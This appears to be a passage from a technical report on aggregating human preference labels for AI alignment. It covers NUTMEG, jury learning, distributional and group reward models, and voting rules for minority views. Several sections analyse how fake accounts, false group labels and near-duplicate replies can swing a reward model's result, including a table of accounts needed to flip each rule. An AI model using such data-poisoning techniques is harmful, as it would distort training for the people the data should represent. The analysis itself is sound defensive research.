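The groups agreed on 80% of the items, so a developer who assumed that the minority shares the majority's view would be right on about 80% of them. NUTMEG was less accurate than that for a minority of 10% with five labels per item. But the developer's assumption would be wrong on nearly all of the items where the groups disagree. Developers use NUTMEG to find those items, and overall accuracy doesn't show how well it did on them.

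The main problem is missing data. With five labels per item and a minority of 10%, about 59% of items receive no label from the minority. For a minority of 20%, the figure is 33%.

Recruiting by group is cheaper than collecting more labels from everyone. If a developer wants an average of three labels per item from a group that makes up 10% of contributors, random assignment would require 15,000 labels for 500 items. Assigning three members of the group to each item would require 1,500, plus any labels the developer wants from everyone else. Ivey and colleagues likewise advise ensuring that each group has enough labels rather than raising the total.

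### Training models on NUTMEG's labels

The third experiment used POPQUORN, a dataset in which contributors of known age, gender, race and education rated how offensive or polite texts were. The researchers turned the five-point ratings into yes-or-no labels. They dropped groups that supplied 5% or less of the ratings, so the results don't cover the smallest minorities.

Ivey and colleagues then trained ModernBERT, a language model with 149 million parameters, to predict each group's labels. They compared four kinds of training data: NUTMEG's labels, majority votes, MACE's labels, and every contributor's original answers. For the model trained on original answers, they averaged the predictions for individual contributors by group. They measured how far each model's predictions were from the range of answers that other members of the group had given.

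On politeness, the models trained on NUTMEG's labels came significantly closer than the others when the researchers grouped people by age, gender or education, but not by race. On offensiveness, the models did not differ significantly.

The politeness result is evidence for filtering within groups, since NUTMEG's labels did better than both the unfiltered answers and the single labels. Nobody marked the invalid responses in advance, so the result can't show how many of the filtered answers were careless and how many were sincere dissent. The models were also text classifiers, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect on a chatbot trained with a reward model.

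From the researchers' reading of the offensiveness data, grouping may not have helped there because some contributors objected to friendly praise because it contained a swear word, a preference that the four traits didn't capture. Some remarks are also ambiguous. A reader can't tell whether "I'd almost forgotten that one. What a gem!" is sarcastic, but NUTMEG would assign each group one reading of it and count the other as spam.

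### Predicting each contributor

Other methods model people individually, without needing a single label for a group. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) trains a model on a dataset of rated online comments to predict how each rater would score the toxicity of a new comment. A developer then chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six men and six women divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The software repeatedly draws juries of raters who fit that description, predicts their ratings, averages the ratings within each jury, and reports the median across juries.

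Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries for this task. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members, as the dataset would have supplied by default. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone.

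Choosing a jury doesn't involve checking whether its members paid attention when they rated comments. Ivey and colleagues point out that jury learning and similar methods make no allowance for mistakes or sabotage. If a contributor clicked at random, the best prediction of their rating is much the same for every comment, and including them on the jury moves the result towards that value. Someone who marked every comment as harmless is worse, because the model can predict their ratings almost perfectly. High predictive accuracy can therefore come partly from careless people whose ratings follow a simple pattern.

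Later methods mostly deal with scale and with overlapping identities. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, describes two. A 2025 method generates a small set of adjustments to the language model for each contributor, so the developer doesn't have to store a separate description of each one. DEM-MoE, from 2026, passes each prediction through specialised parts of a network chosen according to demographic traits, to capture combinations such as older women.

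A more detailed model of each person can also fit more of the noise in that person's answers. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Researchers can remove or down-weight such answers before applying any of these methods, and Ivey and colleagues suggest using NUTMEG to do so.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

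Distributional preference learning, which Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed in 2023, replaces the single score for each reply with a distribution of scores. In its simplest form, each distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the probability that someone prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

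where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

A wide distribution of scores can indicate that a reply divides people. Suppose one reply has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and another has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An ordinary reward model would favour the first. A cautious developer could instead compare the scores at the tenth percentile, which are about −1.6 and 0.2, and choose the second because few people strongly dislike it.

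The method doesn't require contributor identifiers, so it is useful for datasets that lack them. But a single comparison isn't enough to estimate the spread. A 70% preference for A fits a gap of 0.52 between the means if the square root in the formula equals 1, and a gap of 1.05 if it equals 2. The model has to estimate the spread from each reply's results against many others. A divisive reply tends to win a moderate share of its comparisons against both weak and strong alternatives.

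Random clicking has the same effect, since it pulls every share towards 50%. If contributors skim long replies and read short ones, long replies will look more divisive than they are, and a cautious developer will avoid them for the wrong reason. The method has no reliability term to separate random clicking from real disagreement.

Xu and Jurgens describe related models that predict the share of people who would give each label. One 2025 model learns from individual answers and the overall shares at the same time. When each item has several answers, such a model can be trained directly on the spread of those answers, but it still can't distinguish sincere disagreement from insincere answers.

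### Reward models for groups and individuals

The simplest group reward model fits the Bradley-Terry formula to each group's comparisons alone, as in the table of two communities. A small group may then have too few comparisons for a useful estimate. A common remedy is partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall result, and moves it further when the group has supplied less data. For a simple proportion, the estimate is

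$$\text{estimate} = \frac{n \times \text{group's share} + k \times \text{overall share}}{n + k}$$

Here n is the number of answers from the group, and k sets how strongly the estimate is pulled toward the overall rate. Suppose 70% of all contributors prefer A, but everyone in one small group prefers B. With k at 10, five answers from the group give an estimate of 47% for A, and 50 answers give 12%. Partial pooling prevents five careless answers from determining a group's estimate, but it also makes a small group with an unusual view look more like the majority than it is until enough of its members have answered. Xu and Jurgens report that partial pooling is common in practice and consider it the most expressive of the approaches they compare.

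A reward model for individuals needs even more help, because one person may supply only a few dozen comparisons. One solution is to learn a small number of scoring functions from everyone and estimate only how much each person cares about each one:

$$r_i(x) = w_{i1}\,\phi_1(x) + w_{i2}\,\phi_2(x) + \dots$$

In the diagnosis example, $\phi_1$ might measure frankness and $\phi_2$ respect for family custom, and $w_{i1}$ and $w_{i2}$ are person i's weights. LoRe, a method Avinandan Bose and colleagues proposed in 2025, has this form. Kleine Buening and colleagues' median method, described in the previous section, also has this form, with features the developer already knows.

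This structure gives some protection against random responders. Their choices follow none of the functions, so their estimated weights tend to be close to zero, which a developer can look for. But people will also get weights near zero if they sincerely care about something that none of the shared functions measures. If only a few people share that concern, the model is unlikely to learn a function for it. The protection also fails against careless people with a regular habit, such as always choosing the longer reply, because the model can learn a preference for length.

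*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, the 2026 method described in the section on exclusion, is designed for groups. Neither it nor LoRe removes the need to check whether the answers were valid.

### How groups and training choices change a model

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) measured how much such choices matter. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five replies from a chatbot without safety training to prompts about gender, and rated each one for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. They collected 27,375 ratings of 1,761 replies, with about three people rating each reply.

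The extended 2025 version of *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* reports that the researchers had already removed about 25% of recruits from these data because they failed attention checks, finished in under five minutes, or gave the same rating on all five dimensions. The results therefore compare ways of handling the disagreement that remained after exclusion, and they can't show what would happen without exclusion.

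Even after this cleaning, people gave different ratings to the same reply in 85% of cases. The researchers used a regression to look for differences between demographic groups. Seven of its 70 estimated effects were statistically significant, compared with the three or four expected by chance. The study reports the effects as percentages, but they are changes in odds. The last column converts them into shares of people, for an average reply that 40% of the comparison group would describe in this way.

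| Groups | Quality of the reply | Odds ratio | Share, if 40% of the comparison group agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxic | 0.82 | 35% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotypically biased | 0.79 | 35% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 46% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 46% |
| Black participants, compared with White | Sensitive | 1.58 | 51% |
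| Black participants, compared with White | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 49% |
| Ages 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 28% |

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven small language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different selections of the ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored their replies for toxicity from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as yes or no. Its scores agreed with those of human experts on 85% of a sample of 50 replies.

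Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. The lower-scoring models came from the groups that had found the original replies more emotionally aware, possibly because raters who are satisfied with more replies leave less for training to correct.

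These scores don't show which model serves which group best. GPT-4o-mini judged all the models by the same standard, and Black participants might have judged the model trained on their own ratings differently.

### Five ways of handling disagreement

Another experiment in the same study trained models on the same toxicity ratings after combining them in five ways. The last column shows roughly how many ratings each approach leaves for training.

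| Handling of the ratings | Change in toxicity | Ratings left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average them and round to the nearest point | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Keep only unanimous replies | −0.039 | 260 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that suppressing minority perspectives weakens alignment.

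The table supports a narrower conclusion. Keeping every rating left about three times as much data as majority voting, and requiring unanimity left very little, so the amount of data may explain part of those gaps. That can't explain why averaging did so much better than majority voting, since both had the same number of ratings. Like majority voting, averaging reduces each reply to one number and doesn't preserve disagreement, but it does retain some of the strength of people's views. For example, if three people rate a reply 2, 2 and 5, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3.

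Majority voting was also at a disadvantage because there were so few raters. When two people disagree, or three give three different ratings, the label is picked at random. That may be why majority voting did barely better than using one person's rating.

Each of the five approaches also trained a single model for everyone. Keeping more of the ratings helped that model avoid replies that GPT-4o-mini judged toxic, but the experiment didn't test whether the model came closer to what any minority wanted.

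The rating scale and the training method also mattered. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for yes-or-no ratings. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging the original ratings, so people shown only two options might answer differently.

When the goal was both lower toxicity and more emotional awareness, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning that compares a group of replies to the same prompt. The difference between the two training methods was several times larger than the difference between training on women's and men's ratings.

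### Demographic groups and opinion groups

Most of these methods sort people by traits such as gender or age and assume that people who share a trait also share views. In Ali and colleagues' data, people who shared a trait often disagreed. Agreement about toxicity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups. A model that assigned each of those groups one true label would treat many sincere ratings as errors.

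The wider evidence is mixed. Xu and Jurgens cite work in which political and racial attitudes predict judgements of toxicity. In other work they cite, demographic traits don't consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are. They also cite a study in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture did. They warn against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

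Ivey and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead form groups from people's answers, although they didn't test this with NUTMEG. Such groups would fit opinions better, but the developer should first remove people who fail the ten agreed questions. In the earlier 20-question example, people who always click "yes" give identical answers, so software that groups people by similar answers would otherwise put them in a group of their own, and NUTMEG would rate them as perfectly reliable members of it.

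### False group labels

Separating groups also gives people a reason to lie about which group they belong to. Suppose 50 of 1,000 contributors belong to a small religious minority, and someone adds 60 fake accounts that claim to belong to it. The fake accounts supply under 6% of all answers but 55% of the answers attributed to the minority. NUTMEG could then take the fake accounts' answer as the group's true label and treat the real members as spammers when they disagree with it.

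Software makes this easier, since a program like Westwood's could include a religion in the personas it adopts.

A developer can make false claims about people's backgrounds less useful by recording those backgrounds before people know what the project is about, or by recruiting through organisations that already know their members. With either method, some people will refuse to identify themselves, and the developer must protect the data of those who agree. Ali and colleagues let participants decline any question about their background, but NUTMEG requires a group for every participant. A developer can avoid asking about background by sorting people according to their answers, but someone who controls several accounts can then create a new group by giving the same answers from each.

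Capping each group's weight in the final result would limit the damage fake accounts could do to other groups, but it would not protect the real members of the group those accounts had joined.

### Choosing one default

Even with separate estimates for each group or individual, developers sometimes have to choose one behaviour for many users. A chatbot can adapt to a user whose preferences are known, but it needs a default for new users, and a rule about what it will refuse may have to be the same for everyone. Gordon and colleagues write that no classifier can make every user happy, so somebody has to choose whose judgement it follows.

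In the diagnosis example, the larger community has a gap of 1.64 in favour of telling the parent, and the smaller has a gap of 1.73 in favour of family custom. If the developer weights the communities by size, the combined gap is 0.96 and reply A wins. With equal weights, the same ratings give a gap of −0.05 and reply B wins narrowly.

Jury learning makes this choice visible because the developer has to specify who sits on the jury. The developer can also use different juries for different subjects, such as one made up mostly of members of a religion for comments about that religion. However, the method does not determine who should sit on each jury. Xu and Jurgens find a similar gap across the field, where fairness evaluations describe how well models perform for different groups but seldom include an argument for what would be fair.

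## How aggregation rules treat minority views

A developer who has to choose one default for everyone needs an aggregation rule, and reasonable rules give different results even when every response is valid. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Low-income users rely on that information to work out how to afford college.

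Suppose 80 of 100 contributors are high-income students and the other 20 are low-income. Reply A leaves out the grant, reply B mentions it, and everyone rates both from 0 to 1.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from each of the 80 high-income students | 1 | 0.9 |
| Rating from each of the 20 low-income students | 0 | 1 |
| Votes | 80 | 20 |
| Average rating | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Rating from the less satisfied group | 0 | 0.9 |

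A majority vote picks A. The average rating picks B, because A lowers each low-income student's rating much more than B lowers each high-income student's. The max-min rule also picks B, because it selects the option with the highest rating from its least satisfied group. If the developer fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons together, A leads by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

The pooled fit favours the majority's choice because a comparison doesn't record how strongly a contributor prefers one reply to the other. If the low-income students had rated A at 0.99 instead of 0, every comparison and the gap of 1.39 would be the same, but A would now have the higher average rating, 0.998 to 0.92. A developer who has only the comparisons can't tell these two cases apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average ratings from comparisons alone.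 *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the error can be arbitrarily large even with two contributors and two replies, however many comparisons the developer collects.

Collecting ratings solves this problem but brings back the differences in scale and the incentive to exaggerate described in the section on weighting. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

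### Why pooled fitting ranks like a Borda count

In a Borda count, each voter ranks the options, and each option gets one point for every option ranked below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks replies in the same order as their Borda scores. The proof assumes that people compare every pair equally often and that the model can give each reply any score.

The reason lies in how fitting works. Training adjusts each reply's score until the model predicts as many wins for that reply as it had in the data. If p(a,b) is the share of people who prefer reply a to reply b, then at the best fit

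$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}} = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

A reply with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have had more actual wins. The order therefore depends on each reply's average win rate against all the others, and a reply can rank above another that beats it head to head. In practice, a small penalty on large scores ensures that a solution exists, and it doesn't change the order.

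Suppose the developer adds reply C, a badly written version of B that everyone rates at 0.5. The high-income students rank the replies A, B, C, and the low-income students rank them B, C, A. The table also shows what happens if the data contain four versions of C.

| Replies in the data | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | A's lead over B in the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80% | 20% | 1.39 |
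| A, B and C | 80% | 60% | 0.71 |
| A, B and four versions of C | 80% | 84% | −0.23 |

With four versions of C, the fit ranks B first, although no one's preferences have changed and 80% of contributors still prefer A to B. B ranks first because all contributors prefer it to every version of C, while the low-income students prefer every version of C to A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a reply's Borda score is its average percentile. The score replaces the value each person places on a reply with the share of all replies that the person likes less. In the last row of the table, B is one place below A for the high-income students and five places above it for the low-income students. The number of replies between them roughly measures how strongly people feel, but it depends on which other replies happen to be in the data.

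The Borda order matches the order of average ratings if opinions vary in the same way about every reply, but here contributors disagree far more about A than about B. The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their views, a problem that the median method in the section on weighting was designed to address. A student who wants A to win can help it by ranking B below every version of C.

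### Near-duplicate replies

Candidate replies often come from a language model, which may produce many versions of the same answer. Voting theorists call near-identical options clones, and a rule is clone-robust if adding clones barely changes the result. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit is not clone-robust.

Their remedy gives less weight to replies that resemble others. They represent each reply as a point in a space where similar texts are close together. A reply's weight is the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other reply in the data:

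$$w(y) = \frac{\text{volume closer to } y \text{ than to any other reply}}{\text{volume of the whole space}}$$

The method multiplies the penalty for each comparison by the weights of both replies. In the paper's example, three replies at (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-duplicate of the third reply is added at (0.9,1), the two similar replies get weights of 0.025 and 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, slightly more than the original's 0.375, and the other two replies lose only a little.

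If A, B and the cluster of four Cs each have a third of the weight, A's lead over B returns to 0.71, the same as with a single C, rather than to 1.39. The weights remove the effect of duplicates, but the result still depends on which distinct replies the developer included.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". They used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to write the descriptions and play three types of contributor, who differed in how much they valued food, art and romance. The standard fit scored romance highest on the original data, but scored art highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. The weighted fit changed little. The researchers designed the test to show that clones can cause a problem, and they say it doesn't show how often this happens. The theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair of replies, whereas a real reply may appear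 in only one comparison.

The weighting relies on people having similar opinions of similar texts. But a small difference in wording can matter greatly to a few contributors, for example when one of two otherwise identical replies uses a name for an ethnic group that its members find insulting. A measure of similarity that misses this difference would treat the replies as duplicates and halve the weight of the comparisons that reveal the objection.

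Clones can distort a result even when every response is valid. Every contributor in the example with four Cs answered sincerely, so a developer who checks only the contributors would find nothing wrong. Someone who can add replies to the dataset could change the winner without creating fake accounts.

### When the fit contradicts everyone

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tested reward fitting against two standards from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if everybody prefers one reply to another, the preferred reply scores higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule produces that ranking. The example with four Cs violates the second standard if a majority also has a consistent order for the versions of C, because the fit puts B above A although 80% of contributors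 prefer A.

Ge and colleagues assume that a reply's score is a weighted sum of known features and that each contributor's preferences have the same form. They prove that fitting then fails both standards, not only with the Bradley-Terry penalty but with a wide class of similar ones. (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the proof contains a wrong value, which can be corrected without changing the conclusion.)

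A fit can contradict a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain this using an example with only one contributor. Suppose she gives detail a weight of 0.5 and warmth a weight of 1.

| Reply | Detail | Warmth | Her own score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
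| Slightly warmer | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

She prefers the slightly warmer reply to the plain one. But suppose the fitted weights are limited to a total length of 1. Two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in detail, so the penalty is lowest when detail has a weight of nearly 1 and warmth about 0.06. The slightly warmer reply then scores below the plain one.

Disagreement between contributors limits the gap between two scores, even if no one sets a limit. When people split 70–30 over a pair, the gap settles at 0.85. Large, frequent disputes can therefore determine the weights and give the wrong sign to a small difference on which everyone agrees.

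A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the fitted score can still contradict a unanimous preference when it is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or when it comes from a small neural network with limits on its parameters. In theory, changing the data works better. If the comparisons cover every direction of difference equally, and all differences are the same size, a fitted linear score satisfies Pareto optimality. Developers can equalise the sizes by rescaling, but they must choose or reweight comparisons carefully to cover every direction equally. Even then, the fitted score can contradict a consistent majority.

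Ge and colleagues instead replace the fit with a voting rule:

1. For each reply, count how many other replies a majority likes less. This is its Copeland score.
2. Rule out any ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference.
3. Fill the ranking from the top. At each place, put the reply with the highest Copeland score that a linear score could place there.

This rule meets both standards. It requires the developer to know which reply the majority prefers in every pair, and it assumes that a linear score can reproduce each contributor's ranking.

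Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption by letting each reply's score depart from the linear formula by its own correction. They then find the smallest total correction that satisfies the standards. These corrections don't apply to new replies, so a second version of the method also reduces how often the linear formula alone violates the standards. Developers can use that formula to score new replies. On the Machine Deliberation dataset, it had 16.12% fewer violations than an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit.

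These standards do little for minorities specifically. Pareto optimality applies only when everyone agrees, and pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to follow the majority. In the grant example, a rule that meets both standards must pick A. The Borda count picks B when there are four versions of C because it violates pairwise majority consistency. Violating that standard therefore isn't always bad for the minority.

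### When no single score can fit

Groups can produce the same kind of cycle as the contributor who compared replies on accuracy, tone and brevity. Suppose three groups of equal size rank replies A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. To match these shares, A's score would have to exceed B's by ln 2 (about 0.69), B's would have to exceed C's by the same amount, and C's would have to exceed A's, which is impossible. The best fit again gives all three replies the same score.

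Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how this problem depends on the features a reward model can use. They divide a model's avoidable penalty into a part caused by features too coarse to tell replies apart and a part caused by disagreements that no scores can reproduce. More detailed features reduce the first part but can increase the second by exposing more circles like this one. In tests on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot replies, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

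A developer who chooses the level of detail by this total could lose a minority's preferences. A feature that matters to only 2% of contributors has little effect on the average penalty, so dropping it may look like an improvement.

One response to circular majorities is to choose at random between the replies. Hollender and Kraiczy note that Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to fitting scores, corresponds to a voting rule called maximal lotteries. For the three groups above, this rule would choose each reply a third of the time. In the grant example, A beats B outright, so the rule would never choose B, the reply the low-income students prefer.

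### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies the max-min rule to training. It first estimates a separate reward function for each group, then trains the model to raise the lowest group's expected reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_g]$$

Here π is a candidate model and $r_g$ is the score that group g's reward function gives the model's replies. If the estimates are right and training finds the best model, no other model would give the worst-off group a higher expected score.

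Max-min ignores how large each group is and how much everyone else loses. Suppose 98 people rate one reply at 0.9 and another at 0.5, while two people rate them at 0.4 and 0.41. Max-min picks the second reply, so 98 people lose 0.4 each and two gain 0.01 each.

Max-min also needs scores that mean the same thing in every group, and comparisons don't provide them. In the terminal diagnosis example, the larger community had a gap of 1.64 in favour of telling the parent, and the smaller had a gap of 1.73 in favour of family custom. If the developer centres each group's scores on zero, telling the parent leaves the smaller community at −0.87, and following custom leaves the larger one at −0.82, so max-min narrowly picks family custom. But if one in five members of the smaller community had clicked at random, instead of one in ten, its gap would have been only 1.46 and max-min would have picked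 telling the parent. Random clicking makes a group appear to care less, so max-min gives it less protection.

Max-min's choice also depends on the starting point from which gains and losses are measured. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) measure each person's gain or loss against a model that chooses between replies at random. In the grant example, always giving B means a gain of 0.5 for each low-income student and a loss of 0.05 for each high-income student. Always giving A means a loss of 0.5 for each low-income student and a gain of 0.05 for each high-income student. Max-min would choose at random, because any other policy leaves someone worse off than they would be under random choice.

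Trading across questions can avoid this stalemate. Suppose the chatbot answers a second question just as often, and high-income students gain 0.5 from one reply to it while low-income students lose 0.05. If each group gets the reply it prefers on the question it cares about more, both gain 0.225 on average. A developer who applies max-min to each question separately would miss this gain.

Wojtowicz and colleagues treat max-min as a special case of a more flexible rule, which maximises total welfare while limiting how much anyone can lose:

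$$\max \sum_n w_n U_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_n \ge -h \text{ for every person } n$$

$U_n$ is person n's gain over random choice, $w_n$ is the person's weight, and $h$ is the largest loss the developer allows. In the grant example with equal weights, the model can always give B if $h$ is 0.05 or more, and can give B 70% of the time if $h$ is 0.02. The developer has to choose $h$ and needs a reliable estimate of how strongly each person or group feels.

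Some evidence suggests that a cautious rule can work when contributors judge replies by conflicting criteria. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some contributors chose the more helpful reply and others chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on both sets of choices together and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get harmful replies. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 25% of the prompts. That rate fell to 13% when they used a version of distributional preference learning, the method from the previous section that estimates a range of scores, and judged each reply by the bottom 1% of its range. Accuracy at predicting which harmless reply people had found more helpful was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. But each criterion supplied about half of the data, so the test provides little evidence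 about how the rule treats views that only a few contributors hold.

### Multiplying agreement across groups

Group-aware consensus applies to statements that people vote on. If $p_g$ is the estimated share of group g that agrees with a statement, the score is

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_G$$

If 95% of one group and 80% of another agree with a statement, it scores 0.76. That is above the cut-off of 0.723 used in Collective Constitutional AI, the consultation whose moderation is covered in the section on exclusion.

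Because no share exceeds 1, the score can't be higher than the agreement in the least supportive group. Any statement above 0.723 therefore had the estimated support of more than 72.3% of every group, however small. A plain vote doesn't guarantee support in every group. If the first group has 80 people and the second has 20, a statement that 95% of the first and 10% of the second support gets 78% of all votes, but its group-aware score is only 0.095 (0.95 × 0.10).

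The same rule that lets the smaller group block statements it dislikes also prevents it from getting its own proposals accepted without the larger group's support. If 95% of the smaller group and 40% of the larger one support a statement, it scores 0.38 and fails. A request that matters only to one religion's members, such as how a chatbot should refer to their scripture, may fail because others pass or disagree.

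The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. A statement with 86% support in each of two groups scores 0.74 and meets the cut-off. If the software divides the same people into three groups with 86% support in each, the statement scores 0.64 and fails. Taking the square root of the product for two groups, or the cube root for three, would give 0.86 in both cases.

### Giving each group its share

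Proportional rules give a group influence in line with its size. They work most naturally when the developer chooses several things at once, such as the principles in a constitution. In proportional approval voting, which the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, each person marks the options they approve of. The first approved option on the final list is worth 1 point to that person, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. The rule picks the list W with the highest total:

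$$\sum_i \left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m_i(W)}\right)$$

where $m_i(W)$ is the number of options on the list that person i approves of.

Suppose 100 people vote to choose five principles out of ten. Eighty approve of the first five, and the other 20 approve of the second five. Selecting the five principles with the most approvals would select only the ones the larger group approved.

| Principles from the larger group | Principles from the smaller group | Total points |
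|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 182.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 186.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 176.7 |

The best list has one principle from the smaller group, which is its proportional share. More generally, if the list has k places and at least 1/k of the people approve of the same option, the rule will include something that at least one of them approves of.

Groups smaller than that have no guarantee of representation, so a view held by 2% of people would be guaranteed a place only on a list of about 50 principles. The principles on a proportional list can also conflict. If one requires the chatbot to be frank about illness and another requires it to defer to the family, someone must still decide which applies.

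Carelessly excluding responses can undo the guarantee. The filter in the earlier example, which removed 5% of the majority and 30% of the minority, would leave 76 people in the larger group and 14 in the smaller one here. A fifth principle from the larger group would then add 15.2 points, while the first from the smaller group would add 14, so the smaller group would lose its only place.

When the developer needs a single reply, the proportional equivalent is a lottery called random dictatorship, which picks one contributor at random and follows that person's choice. In the grant example, it gives A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that nobody can gain by misreporting under this rule, and that if everyone has the same preferences, the rule follows them. They also show that a single model can achieve the same average effects as the lottery. In this example,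 however, the lottery's average rating is only 0.82, compared with 0.92 for always giving B, and low-income students would still miss the information in four conversations out of five.

If 80% of annotators prefer answer A and 20% prefer answer B, a Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward ln 4 higher than B's. The 80–20 split can be recovered from that gap, but reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards giving A every time, so B no longer appears in proportion to its support.

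### The same rules with invalid responses

Suppose 10% of the contributors in the grant example answer at random. The recorded share for A falls from 80% to 77%, and the pooled score gap falls from 1.39 to 1.21. If the random ratings average 0.5, the average rating becomes 0.77 for A and 0.88 for B. The winner under each rule stays the same. A random dictatorship selects B 23% of the time instead of 20%, though half of the random answers favor A.

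Rules that depend on unanimity are more sensitive to a few random responders. If 90 people prefer one reply and ten flip coins, the chance that all 100 agree is about one in 1,000, so Pareto optimality would almost never apply. The developer could treat 90% agreement as unanimous, but that would also override a sincere minority of 10%.

The aggregation rules differ more against coordinated fake accounts. The next table shows how many fake accounts an attacker would have to add to the 100 real contributors to change the result, assuming each one gives the most damaging answers possible.

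| Rule | Result without fake accounts | Fake accounts needed to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, or pooled fit to A and B | A | 61 |
| Average rating | B | 13 |
| Pooled fit with four versions of C | B | 5 |
| Max-min | B | 1, if it counts as a group |
| Random dictatorship | A 80% of the time | Each account shifts the odds by less than one point |

Under max-min, a single fake group that rates B at 0 lowers B's worst rating from 0.9 to 0. This ties B with A, which the low-income students already rate at 0. If they had rated A at 0.1, A would win. The fake group's size makes no difference. The regularised median would limit how far each account can move its own group's rating, but this doesn't help if the group consists only of fake accounts.

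Group-aware consensus has the same weakness. Suppose the software found a third group of random responders, who agree with every statement half the time. The statement that scored 0.76 would fall to 0.38. No statement could score above 0.5, so none would clear a fixed cut-off of 0.723. Even the cube root of 0.38 is only 0.72, below the equivalent cut-off of 0.85 for a single group.

The damage is smaller if the developer takes statements from the top of the ranking, as Collective Constitutional AI did. A group of random responders that agreed with every statement exactly half the time would halve every score without changing the order. But in a group of 20, agreement would often be as low as 39% or as high as 61%, which could move a statement with a score of 0.60 above one with 0.76.

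The effect also depends on the kind of invalid answer. A group that always clicks "agree" does no harm because it multiplies every score by about 1, but one that always clicks "disagree" brings every score close to 0. Random responders might not form a group at all, unlike people who repeat one answer or accounts that share a script.

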